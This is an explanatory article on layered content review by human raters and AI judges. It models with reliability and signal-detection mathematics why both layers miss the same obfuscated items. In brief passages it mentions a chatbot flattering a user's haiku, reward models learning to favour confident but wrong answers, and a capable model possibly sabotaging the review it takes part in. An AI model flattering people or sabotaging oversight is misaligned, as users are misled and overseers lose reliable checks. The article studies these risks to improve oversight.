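# When human raters and AI judges miss the same things: layered review of obfuscated content

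## Layered review and the assumption of separate failures

In layered review, two or more reviewers, who may be people or models, check the same items and decide whether each is acceptable, true or good. The items may be social media posts, a chatbot's answers or documents for a training set. Online platforms, AI developers and dataset builders often pair people with language models, expecting one to catch what the other misses. This works only to the extent that the two make mistakes on different items. That is most doubtful for obfuscated content, meaning content whose fault is hard to see because of its wording, length, coding or framing, whether or not anyone intended to hide it.

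Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai added one invented recommendation to each of a set of real hospital discharge summaries. HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026) reports that one of these recommendations told a patient with bleeding from oesophagitis, an inflammation of the gullet, to "drink cold milk". The experiment tested only language models, but suppose that a company collecting medical text puts the same note through a two-step review, starting with a language model. The model passes the note because nearly everything in it is genuine and the tone is clinical. This outcome is realistic, because errors in such notes fooled the models more often than errors in social media conversations did, according to Khaleej Times' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026).

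The note then goes to a rater whom the company recruited online and who has no medical training. The rater may take the medical vocabulary itself as the sign of credibility and never weigh the claim. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, a viewpoint article, proposes the term "clinical language shielding" for this effect. If the rater also approves the note, the company has two approvals for false advice and cannot tell this note from one that both reviewers rightly passed.

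A miss occurs when a reviewer accepts a faulty item, and a false alarm occurs when a reviewer rejects a sound one. A joint miss occurs when every layer accepts the same faulty item, as with the note.

### Who reviews, and for what

Content moderators are people who apply a platform's rules to users' posts. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has outsourced part of this work to contract companies, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026).

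Crowd raters are people recruited online and paid to label or compare items, usually without specialist training. Their labels can be used to train AI systems. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers collect human judgments of a model's outputs, train a second model (the reward model) to score outputs as the raters would, and use those scores to steer the first model. The method depends on raters recognising a good answer and on the reward model representing their preferences faithfully. If a rater misses a fault, the damage can therefore extend well beyond that item, because the reward model learns to give similar faults high scores.

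An AI judge is a language model that scores, compares or classifies content. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) report in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that AI judges now grade benchmarks, filter training text, supply reward signals and monitor systems in use. They attribute the appeal of AI judges to models being cheaper, faster and more plentiful than human annotators. In some training pipelines, an AI judge replaces or supplements human raters, working from principles that people have written.

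### Arrangements and decision rules

In the simplest arrangement, both reviewers judge every item and neither sees the other's verdict. This is expensive because people have to read everything, and sometimes it is impossible. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition of an expert assessment of AI risks, give the example of chat applications with millions of users, where decisions come too fast for a person to check each one before it takes effect.

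Most large systems therefore ration human attention. One way is to have a model filter posts first, either removing apparent violations or clearing posts that look harmless, and show moderators the rest. Meta's language models take posts out of moderation queues that they classify as harmless with high confidence, according to TechRound's account of the company's integrity report for early 2025. The models' share of the work has since grown. heise online, relaying the *Financial Times*, reported that language models had replaced half of all human review requests, and that Meta expected AI to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain content types by the end of 2026. A post that a model clears from the queue is reviewed only by that model, even if the system has many moderators at later stages.

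Another way is escalation, in which the model settles the clear cases and passes doubtful ones to a person. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, describes escalation pathways as a set of triggers, named parties and response times. The trigger can also be risk. Meta (2026) plans to keep people on its highest-risk decisions, such as appeals against a disabled account and reports to law enforcement, while AI takes over repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas like scams and drug sales, where offenders keep changing tactics. When the trigger is doubt, escalation works only if the model is unsure about the cases it would get wrong. A model that mistakes confident medical language for truth would not escalate the discharge note.

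In the remaining common arrangement, the person sees the model's verdict before deciding. This saves time and gives the person a hint about where to look, but the person's judgment is then no longer fully independent of the model's.

Whenever two reviewers judge the same item, someone has to settle what happens when they disagree. There are two basic rules:

- Reject if either objects. A faulty item gets through only if both reviewers miss it, but a false alarm by either one is enough to remove a sound item.
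- Reject only if both object. Sound items are safer, since it takes two false alarms to remove one, but a miss by either reviewer lets a faulty item through.

Suppose 100 posts break the rules, and the moderator and the model each miss 20 of them. If one objection is enough to remove a post, between 0 and 20 of the bad posts stay up, depending on how many both reviewers miss. If removal requires both to object, between 20 and 40 stay up. A platform that mainly fears harm will tend to remove posts on one objection, while one that mainly fears taking down legitimate speech will tend to require two.

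The arrangement of the layers often determines the rule without anyone choosing it. When a model clears harmless-looking posts before moderators see them, a post comes down only if the model doesn't clear it and a moderator then rejects it. This is the both-must-object rule, even if the organisation thinks of its moderators as an extra safeguard. When a filter removes suspected violations and moderators check the rest, an objection from either is enough to remove a post.

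Some systems instead send items to a further check when reviewers disagree. This doesn't help when both reviewers miss the same problem, because they agree and the item is never sent on. Gorbett and colleagues call this "false agreement" and treat it as the blind spot of any oversight that relies on disagreement.

### Defence in depth

The case for adding layers comes from safety engineering, where the principle is called defence in depth. The main US nuclear regulator describes it as building several independent and redundant layers so that safety never rests on one alone. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) adapts that definition for AI and traces similar ideas in aviation, chemical plants and biosecurity. The principle is often pictured as a stack of Swiss cheese slices. Every slice has holes, and an accident normally happens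 only where the holes line up.

AI safety researchers have adopted the principle with little change. In the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues define it as "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence", so that if one fails, the others still work. The 2025 edition used almost the same words. Both editions compare the approach to protection against infectious disease, in which vaccines, masks and hand-washing together cut the risk substantially, although none is fully effective. For AI, the 2026 edition suggests combining a safety-trained model with input and output filters and content monitors.

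The important word in the definition, "independent", has two meanings. Safeguards can be independent in design, meaning that different people built them from different parts to work without each other, or statistically independent, meaning that the failure of one does not change the probability that the other has failed too. Only statistical independence justifies multiplying the layers' miss rates together, the calculation that makes layering so attractive. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states this condition explicitly, and says of defence in depth that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

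How much an extra layer of review helps depends on whether the layers fail independently. Dung and Mai imagine ten safety techniques, each of which fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion times. If the failures are perfectly correlated, that happens one time in ten, and nine of the techniques add nothing. Their examples are methods for training safe AI systems rather than reviewers of content, but the same reasoning applies to a human moderator and an AI model.

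Safeguards that are built separately can still fail together. In January 1961, a US bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one and, as Ee and colleagues recount, the aircraft's break-up made two more ineffective, but the last one held. A calculation that treated the four mechanisms as independent would have missed the possibility that a single event could disable several of them.

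Organisations seldom check whether people and language models fail separately, perhaps because the two seem so different. Gorbett and colleagues, who studied pairs of models, write that the assumption of different failures is almost never tested even there. Average accuracy doesn't show whether two reviewers miss the same things. Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that Meta says its newer systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans and find 10 percent more violations, while employees complain that the systems misread nuance, particularly outside English. Both could be true whether or not moderators would have missed the same posts as the models. Meta's statement that its AI systems found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught is more relevant because it covers what people missed, but it includes no matching figure for what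 people caught and the AI missed.

### Three sources of shared failure

Reviewers can miss the same items for three quite different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The simplest reason reviewers miss the same faults is difficulty. Some faults are hard for everyone to spot because nothing on the surface of the item reveals them. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a chatbot's advice on whether to prescribe warfarin, a blood thinner, to a 75-year-old woman with several conditions. Judging the answer takes medical expertise, and even an experienced doctor needs time and close attention. Two reviewers will both tend to fail on items like this, even if they have never had any contact.

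When some items are harder for both reviewers, the two will miss more of the same items than multiplying their miss rates predicts, even if their errors on any given item are independent. Suppose that 50 of 100 faulty items are plain and both reviewers catch all of them, while each reviewer misses 20 of the 50 hard ones at random. Each has an overall miss rate of 20 percent, so multiplying the rates predicts 4 joint misses. The expected number is 8, because all the misses fall among the hard items, where each reviewer's miss rate is 40 percent.

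Influence arises from the review procedure, when one reviewer's verdict affects the other's. The best-known form is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or lack of output, even when it is wrong. A moderator who sees no warning beside a post, for example, may take that as clearance. Bengio and colleagues count automation bias among the limits of human oversight, in the same edition that recommends independent layers. *LAAF* distinguishes substantive review, in which a person actively questions the evidence and reasoning, from ceremonial review, a formal sign-off. It reports repeated warnings in the literature that substantive review becomes ceremonial when reviewers are overloaded or the output is fluent enough. Hiding the model's verdict until the person has decided removes this kind of influence, but the content remains just as difficult to judge.

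Shared habits are harder to see because they form before the review begins. Meta trained its moderation models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise online. If those reviewers regularly let a certain kind of post through, a model that learned from them may do the same, even if it works alone and no moderator sees its verdict. Similarly, if raters favour a confident tone over a correct answer, a reward model trained on their ratings can learn to do the same. People and models may also pick up the same habit separately, from the same body of writing. For example, medical vocabulary usually accompanies medical knowledge, so both kinds of reviewer may have learned to associate the two.

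In practice, several of these sources can contribute to the same miss. The rater who approves the discharge note may lack the knowledge to spot the error, may have seen that the model had already passed it, and may accept clinical prose for much the same reason that the model does. Counting joint misses is not enough to separate these sources. That requires an experiment that varies one and holds the others constant, for example by showing the model's verdict to some raters and hiding it from the rest.

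### Four kinds of obfuscation

Obfuscated content can be the work of someone trying to get past reviewers, but it need not be. Much of it comes from ordinary professional writing, or from a model that has learned what raters like. Four kinds matter here:

- Jargon, polish and vague wording. The prose sounds expert, or commits itself to so little that a false claim is hard to pin down.
- Length and volume. The fault is a small part of a long document, like the single invented line in a real discharge summary, or it arrives in a stream so large that each item gets very little time.
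- Coded language. Words, emoji or slang carry a meaning for insiders that outsiders do not see. Meta mentions code words that change rapidly and differ by region.
- Content shaped to win approval. The framing flatters or reassures the reviewer. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that calls a user's haiku lovely and fails to mention that it has the wrong number of syllables.

An item can belong to more than one kind, and each kind may not affect people and models equally. A long document tires a person but not a model. A moderator from the town where a new slang term is used may recognize it immediately, while a model whose training ended before anyone used the term may not understand it.

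### Three positions

There are three broad positions on how far people and models fail separately. The complementarity view is that they make different mistakes, so using both can work better than using either alone; Meta describes the pair as "each strengthening the other". The shared-failure view is that much the same things fool both, so a second approval adds far less than it seems to. The procedural view is that the overlap depends on who sees what, in which order, with how much time and under which decision rule, rather than being a fixed property of people and models.

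## How much a second reviewer adds

Each of these three positions is a view about how common joint misses are. For two reviewers, that depends on how often each one misses and how much their misses overlap. Reliability engineers worked out much of the mathematics for backup pumps and duplicate software. The same mathematics applies to people and language models, provided every item is either faulty or sound and someone can eventually find out which.

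### The joint-miss rate

The first reviewer misses a share p₁ of the faulty items, the second misses a share p₂, and a share J is missed by both. If each reviewer scores 1 for a missed item and 0 for a caught one, their average scores are p₁ and p₂. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both reviewers miss the item, so its average is J. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, so J = p₁p₂ + covariance.

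Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of the two scores gives the error correlation, ρ. A score that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so the equation becomes:

J = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The product p₁p₂ is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the rest comes from correlated errors.

Two reviewers cannot both miss more items than the better one misses alone, so J is at most min(p₁, p₂), the smaller of the two miss rates. J reaches that limit exactly when the weaker reviewer misses every item the better one misses, and so catches nothing extra, even if a single objection is enough to reject an item. The two reviewers can still behave differently, since the weaker one may miss many other items as well. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of miss rates of 10 and 5 percent. The joint miss rate would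 be 0.5 percent of faulty items if the errors were independent and 5 percent if they overlapped completely, with no change in either reviewer's accuracy.

*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes an emergency cooling system with two similar pumps that both fail whenever conditions are harsh enough and never otherwise. Because their failures overlap completely, the second pump adds no benefit, and testing one pump at a time would not reveal this.

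Coverage puts the same information on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the share of the better reviewer's misses that the other reviewer catches:

coverage = 1 − J / min(p₁, p₂)

With independent errors, coverage is simply the weaker reviewer's overall catch rate. At the upper limit of J, coverage is zero.

Correlation is a less reliable guide to the value of a second layer, because its highest possible value depends on the miss rates. Setting J to its upper limit and solving for ρ gives

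ρ_max = (min(p₁, p₂) − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

which equals 1 only if both reviewers miss equally often. For a reviewer who misses 5 percent and another who misses 40 percent, it is about 0.28. A correlation of 0.28 may look modest, but for this pair it means that the weaker reviewer catches nothing that the better one missed. For two reviewers who each miss 5 percent, the same correlation leaves coverage at 68 percent.

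If p₁ and p₂ add up to more than 1, both reviewers must miss at least a fraction p₁ + p₂ − 1 of the faulty items, however different the reviewers are. This lower limit seldom matters for easy material, but it can matter a great deal for obfuscated content.

### Correlation without communication

Software engineers once hoped that programs written by separate teams to the same specification would fail independently, so that when they ran side by side, one could compensate for another's faults. In the 1980s John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this with 27 versions of a program and a million test cases. Simultaneous failures were far more common than if the versions had failed independently, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini recount in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001). According to Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity*, some critics objected that the programmers were students,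 but a theoretical analysis supported the result.

That analysis was the work of Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They imagined a large population of programmers who might write the program, and for each input x they defined θ(x) as the proportion whose programs would fail on it. This is a measure of the input's difficulty. If two programs come from the population at random, without any contact between their authors, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². The chance that both fail on an input chosen at random is the average of θ² over all inputs, and

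average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Variance is never negative, so joint failures are never rarer than the product of the averages. The two are equal only if every input that occurs is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee considered equal difficulty unlikely in most applications.

In content review, likewise, one reviewer's miss suggests that the item is hard, so the next reviewer is more likely to miss it too. Multiplying the reviewers' average miss rates therefore underestimates how often both miss an item, and the error is large when most items are easy and failures are concentrated in a few. Littlewood and colleagues construct an example in which all programs handle the same 99 percent of inputs correctly, and between 10 and 70 percent of programs fail on each remaining input. On average, a single program fails on 0.58 percent of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs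 would both fail on about 0.003 percent of inputs. In the example, both fail on 0.37 percent, more than a hundred times that figure, so adding a second program removes only about a third of the failures.

People and language models do not come from the same population, though, and they may find different things difficult. Littlewood and Miller covered this possibility in 1989 in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, which extends the analysis to programs written by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and the result becomes:

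J = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

θ_A(x) is the probability that a person misses item x, and θ_B(x) is the probability that a model misses it. Their covariance is positive if the two tend to miss the same items and negative if one tends to catch what the other misses. When it is negative, the pair does better than two independent reviewers would.

Negative covariance does occur. Bishop describes an experiment in which pairs of faults in two programs caused failures together anywhere from far more often to far less often than independence predicts. In the most strongly negative cases, one program's fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other's only a wrong 0, so they never failed on the same input. But Littlewood and colleagues think nobody could currently justify assuming negative covariance in a real application, and they think positive covariance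 is more likely.

The equation assumes that, for any given item, one reviewer's miss does not change the other's chance of missing it. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, apply the equation to a radiologist and a program that both look for signs of breast cancer in X-ray images. They doubt that the assumption holds once the radiologist sees the program's marks, even if the radiologist is told to look at the unmarked images first. When one reviewer influences the other, the basic formula for J still holds, but differences in difficulty no longer account for all of the correlation.

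### Plain and obfuscated items

As an invented example, suppose 10 percent of the faulty items in a stream are obfuscated and the rest are plain. A person and a model each miss 5 percent of the plain items, but the person misses 60 percent of the obfuscated ones and the model misses 70 percent. Neither sees the other's verdict, and their errors on any given item are independent.

The joint-miss rate is calculated by multiplying the two reviewers' miss rates within each kind of item, then averaging. Both reviewers miss 0.25 percent of plain items (5 percent of 5 percent) and 42 percent of obfuscated ones (60 percent of 70 percent), so the joint-miss rate is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 42 = 4.4 percent. This is nearly four times the 1.2 percent obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates, which are 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 60 = 10.5 percent for the person and 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 70 = 11.5 percent for the model.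 The error correlation is about 0.33. Coverage, the share of the person's misses that the model catches, is 58 percent, compared with 88.5 percent if their errors were independent.

The reason is that the person's misses are not typical of the stream. Obfuscated items make up 10 percent of all faulty items but 57 percent of those the person misses. The model also handles obfuscated items worst, so it misses 42 percent of what the person missed.

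The result depends heavily on the share of obfuscated items:

| Share obfuscated | Person misses | Model misses | Product of averages | Actual joint misses | Correlation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0 | 95% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 11.5% | 1.2% | 4.4% | 0.33 | 58% |
| 50% | 32.5% | 37.5% | 12.2% | 21.1% | 0.39 | 35% |
| 100% | 60% | 70% | 42% | 42% | 0 | 30% |

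In the bottom row the correlation is zero because every item is now equally hard, yet 42 percent of the faulty items get past both reviewers. Independent errors are of limited use here because one reviewer misses 60 percent of the faulty items and the other misses 70 percent. Even if their errors overlapped as little as possible, at least 30 percent of the items would still get past both (60 + 70 − 100). An organisation that measured only error correlation would see no difference between the top and bottom rows. The share of obfuscated items may also rise over time, for instance if authors keep revising their content until reviewers approve it.

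With the same numbers, improving the model on obfuscated items reduces joint misses more than improving it on plain items. If the developer cuts the model's misses on plain items from 5 to 0.5 percent, its overall miss rate falls from 11.5 to about 7.5 percent, a large gain on any ordinary accuracy test, but joint misses fall only from 4.4 to 4.2 percent. If the developer instead cuts misses on obfuscated items from 70 to 60 percent, the overall miss rate falls by just one percentage point, but joint misses fall to 3.8 percent.

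Strigini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for cancer screening. In their illustrative example, a radiologist who sees the program's marks misses 18.9 percent of cancers. Making the program ten times less likely to miss easy cases reduces this to 18.7 percent. The same improvement on difficult cases reduces it to 17.1 percent, although difficult cases are only a tenth of the total.

Pairing a person with a model can work less well than pairing two people. In the original example, adding a second person with the same miss rates as the first would reduce joint misses to 3.8 percent, compared with 4.4 percent for adding the model, provided that the two people's errors on each item were independent. The model adds less because it is worse on obfuscated items and no better on plain ones. Littlewood and colleagues make the general point that pairing a reliable version with a very different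 but less reliable one can be worse than pairing two of the more reliable kind.

The comparison changes if the reviewers have different specialities. Suppose half the obfuscated items are coded slang and half are long documents. The person misses 30 percent of the slang and 90 percent of the long documents, while the model misses 95 and 45 percent. Their average miss rates on obfuscated items are still 60 and 70 percent, and their overall miss rates are unchanged. The person and the model now jointly miss 3.7 percent of faulty items, while two such people would miss 4.7 percent. The 3.7 percent is still about three times the 1.2 percent obtained by multiplying the person's and the model's overall miss rates, because both reviewers find both kinds of obfuscated item harder than plain ones.

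These are all averages over imagined populations of reviewers, and a particular moderator paired with a particular model may do better or worse. In Knight and Leveson's data, majority votes among three programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, but some were considerably less reliable than some single programs. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that developers have to measure the dependence between failures instead of assuming a value for it. For content review, this means having both reviewers judge the same faulty items, including enough obfuscated ones, and counting how many both accept.

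### The price in false alarms

A low joint-miss rate is not enough to show that a second reviewer has any skill. Suppose one objection is enough to reject an item, and the second reviewer ignores the content and rejects one item in five at random. That reviewer will still catch 20 percent of the first reviewer's misses (a coverage of 20 percent), but will also reject one in five of the sound items that the first reviewer would have passed.

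The formula for joint misses also works for false alarms, with false-alarm rates in place of miss rates. If f₁ and f₂ are the two reviewers' false-alarm rates and F is the share of sound items that both reject, rejecting an item when either reviewer objects gives a false-alarm rate of f₁ + f₂ − F. Two independent reviewers with rates of 5 percent each would reject 9.75 percent of sound items. Correlation lowers this share because two false alarms on the same item count only once. Requiring both reviewers to object lowers the false-alarm rate to F but raises the miss rate to p₁ + p₂ − J. In the example with 10 percent obfuscated items, that is 17.6 percent, which is higher than either reviewer's miss rate alone.

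A single reviewer can also miss less by becoming stricter, but will then raise more false alarms. The proper comparison is therefore between two layers and one stricter layer with the same false-alarm rate. This comparison requires a measure of skill that does not change with strictness. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how observers pick out signals from noise, provides one.

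In this theory a reviewer's impression of each item is a single number, and the reviewer rejects the item if that number exceeds a threshold. Impressions of sound items follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Impressions of faulty items follow a distribution of the same shape with mean d, and the two overlap less as d grows. Becoming stricter lowers a reviewer's threshold but does not change d. *A tutorial on cue combination and Signal Detection Theory* (Jones, 2016) shows how to calculate d, usually called d′ ("d-prime"), from observed decisions by converting the share of faulty items rejected and the share of sound items rejected (false alarms) into positions on the standard normal curve and subtracting the second from the first. A reviewer who rejects 64 percent of faulty items and 5 percent of sound ones has a d of about 2.

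Two independent reviewers, each with d = 2 and a 5 percent false alarm rate, would each miss 36 percent of faulty items alone. If either can reject an item, they jointly miss 13 percent, but false alarms rise to 9.75 percent. A single reviewer who became strict enough to produce 9.75 percent false alarms would miss 24 percent. So making one reviewer stricter could achieve roughly half of the reduction in misses, and the second reviewer adds only the rest, from 24 to 13 percent.

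### When the weaker signal adds nothing

Rejecting content when either reviewer objects uses only their two verdicts. In principle, an organisation could do better by combining the reviewers' underlying impressions, for example by asking each for a score. Combining these impressions gives an upper limit on what a second reviewer can contribute.

Let the stronger reviewer have signal strength d₁ and the weaker one d₂, and let ρ now stand for the correlation between their impressions among items of the same status, faulty or sound. This is a different quantity from the correlation between misses. Combine the impressions x₁ and x₂ into a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Moving from sound to faulty items raises the mean of the sum by w₁d₁ + w₂d₂. Its variance is w₁² + w₂² + 2ρw₁w₂. The strength of the combined signal is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation:

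d = (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂) / √(w₁² + w₂² + 2ρw₁w₂)

The weights that make this as large as possible are proportional to d₁ − ρd₂ for the stronger reviewer and d₂ − ρd₁ for the weaker one. Substituting them gives:

d = √((d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²))

Squaring and rearranging makes the weaker reviewer's contribution visible:

d² = d₁² + (d₂ − ρd₁)² / (1 − ρ²)

If ρ = d₂/d₁, the added term is zero. The weaker reviewer's weight is also zero, and the combined strength is exactly d₁. For signal strengths of 2 and 1.5, this happens at a correlation of 0.75. The weaker reviewer may be quite competent alone, but everything useful in that reviewer's impression is already in the stronger reviewer's. Much of the benefit disappears well before that point:

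| Correlation between impressions | Combined strength | Misses at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 2.08 | 33% |
| 0.75 | 2.00 | 36% |

The stronger reviewer alone also misses 36 percent. At a correlation of 0.75, letting either reviewer reject an item would be worse than using the stronger reviewer alone at the same false-alarm rate, because it gives weight to the weaker reviewer's opinion, which the best combination ignores.

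Above a correlation of 0.75, the combined strength rises again, but the formula gives the weaker reviewer a negative weight, so a high score from that reviewer would count in the item's favour. The two reviewers' impressions are then so closely linked that the weaker one is mainly useful for estimating the noise they share and subtracting it. The mathematics is sound, but applying it would require knowing the correlation precisely, and an ordinary review system cannot treat an objection as a reason to approve.

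These results assume that the impressions are normally distributed, with the same spread and correlation for faulty and sound items, and that whoever combines them knows the best weights and sees the full scores instead of two yes-or-no verdicts. Jones warns that the assumptions behind such formulas are rarely strictly correct. A mixture of plain and obfuscated items would break the first assumption, because the faulty items would form two clusters, one close to the sound items. The formula is more credible within a single kind of item, where the strengths may be much lower than the overall averages.

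The broader pattern also appears in medical prediction. *Predictive accuracy of risk factors and markers*, a simulation study, found that adding a risk factor improved accuracy most when it was uncorrelated with the existing predictor, and less as the correlation grew.

### Panels and effective votes

Organisations with more than two reviewers often take a majority vote, which limits false alarms but can fail badly on hard items. Eckhardt and Lee showed that adding more independently written programs to a majority vote eventually eliminates failures on inputs that fewer than half of the programs get wrong, but makes failure certain on inputs that more than half get wrong.

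The person in the earlier example misses 60 percent of obfuscated items, so a large enough panel of similar people, deciding by majority vote, would miss almost all of them. One such person misses 10.5 percent of faulty items overall, a panel of three misses 7.1 percent, and a panel of five misses 6.9 percent. With larger panels, the rate rises again towards 10 percent, the share of faulty items that are obfuscated, because these panels correct nearly every error on plain items but are more likely to accept obfuscated ones.

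Even a small correlation can matter when there are many votes. *Prospects for developing an accurate diagnostic biomarker panel for low prevalence cancers* models a cancer test that combines 40 weak markers, each of which detects 32 percent of cancers and raises false alarms in 5 percent of healthy people. With the whole panel's false-alarm rate held to 1 percent, the test finds at least 99 percent of cancers if the markers are uncorrelated, 94 percent if their average correlation is 0.05, and 84 percent if it is 0.15.

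The effective number of votes summarises this loss. Suppose that n reviewers vote, that every vote has variance σ², and that every pair of votes has correlation ρ. The average of the votes then has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For independent votes it would be σ²/n. The panel's average is therefore as noisy as that of a smaller number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Reviewers count as n effective votes if their errors are uncorrelated and as one if their errors are perfectly correlated, where n is the number of reviewers. As n grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so at a correlation of 0.33 no panel can exceed about three. The person and the model in the example with 10 percent obfuscated items count as 1.5 votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to the errors of nine AI judges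 and found about 2.2 effective votes. Measured differences in item difficulty explained little of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

The formula assumes that all pairs are about equally correlated, so a single average can hide one unusually independent reviewer among several whose votes are nearly identical. It also measures only how much independent information the votes contain, not whether they tend to be right. If all the faulty items are obfuscated and equally hard, nine people who each independently miss 60 percent of them count as nine full votes, but a majority vote accepts 73 percent of the faulty items.

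## The case that people and models make different mistakes

On the complementarity view, the faulty items that people find hard are mostly different from the ones that models find hard. If so, the covariance between the difficulty functions of people and models is small or even negative.

People and models have different strengths, so we might expect them to make different mistakes. A model can recall a wide range of facts, repeat a search dozens of times and read a long file without tiring. People know the setting an item comes from, have first-hand experience of things a model has only read about, and can distrust a well-worded answer. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found some of these differences when they compared online raters with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini (*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, 2026). In tests of whether an AI assistant was deceiving its user, people caught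 social engineering (manipulating someone into giving up information or access), while the model caught technical threats. In records of AI agents at work, people noticed warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, and the model found sabotage inside routine operations. On factual questions, people did well when a single search was enough, and the model did better when a question took several steps.

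Much of the case comes from a group at Google DeepMind, whose main study is *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). The group also gives two reasons for keeping people involved that don't depend on people being more accurate. The first is trust, since a very capable model might sabotage the review, whereas institutions have long experience of guarding against bad human actors. The second is that people are the source of human values. In the discussion of an earlier post with the same title (Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, 2024), Bridgers wrote that "humans are definitionally the source of information about human values". A commenter accepted this but replied that a good enough model could predict what a committee of people would decide, so the committee would not need to meet. The argument from values is also stronger for questions of preference than for questions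 of fact, and it doesn't show that an untrained rater will spot false advice in a discharge summary.

### When a mixed pair wins

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out when a person and a model make a better pair than two people or two models. This is a harder test than whether the pair beats its better member working alone, and a fairer one for an organisation that can afford two reviewers of any kind.

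In their theory, each reviewer forms a score for every possible label, and the correct label tends to score higher. Let d_H be the size of this advantage for a person, measured in standard deviations, and d_M its size for a model. The strength of the mixed pair follows the formula for combining two correlated impressions, given earlier. The mixed pair wins if

√((d_H² + d_M² − 2ρ_HM·d_H·d_M) / (1 − ρ_HM²))

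is greater than both d_H·√(2 / (1 + ρ_HH)), the strength of two people, and d_M·√(2 / (1 + ρ_MM)), the strength of two models. Here ρ_HM is the correlation between a person's scores and a model's, ρ_HH the correlation between two people's, and ρ_MM the correlation between two models'. If the person and the model are equally strong, the condition reduces to ρ_HM being lower than both of the other correlations. If one is weaker, the pair needs more independence to make up for it.

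145 participants and five image-recognition networks sorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bears, boats and ovens. The researchers distorted each of 1,200 photographs to four degrees, which gave 4,800 images. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. So people and networks differed from each other more than they differed among themselves.

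Lower correlation between a person and a network was not always enough to make them the better pair. Steyvers and colleagues describe a fairly narrow range of relative accuracy within which a mixed pair outperforms both two people and two networks. With correlations of 0.33 for a person and a network, 0.62 for two people and 0.71 for two networks, the model's strength must be between about 0.79 and 1.39 times the person's. Even if the person's and the model's scores were uncorrelated, the range would be about 0.48 to 2.43. Pairing a person with AlexNet, the weakest network, sometimes gave worse results than pairing two people.

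Within the band, a model that is somewhat less accurate than a person can be a more useful second reviewer than another person, and a person can still be useful once models are more accurate. It is uncertain how far this applies to text, because language models, unlike image networks, learn from human writing. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the method to language models and estimates the correlation between person and model from data.

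### Routing by confidence

Steyvers and colleagues combined two judgments on every image. Escalation takes less human work because people decide only the items on which the model's confidence is low. Jain and colleagues tested escalation on fact-checking.

The study used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct. The AI judge was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on human demonstrations of fact-checking. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict.

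To measure the AI judge's confidence, the researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded outputs that failed an automatic format check, which left about 33. The most common verdict counted as the AI's answer, and the share of remaining outputs that gave it counted as the confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 outputs rated a sentence accurate, the confidence was 0.61. Because there were only two possible verdicts, the confidence could not fall below 0.5.

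A group of 475 crowd raters judged the same sentences without AI help, though they could search the web. Individual raters were right 75.1 percent of the time, the majority vote 80.6 percent (an appendix gives 84.7 percent), and the AI 87.7 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the human majority was right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI 60.5 percent. Using the human verdict on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

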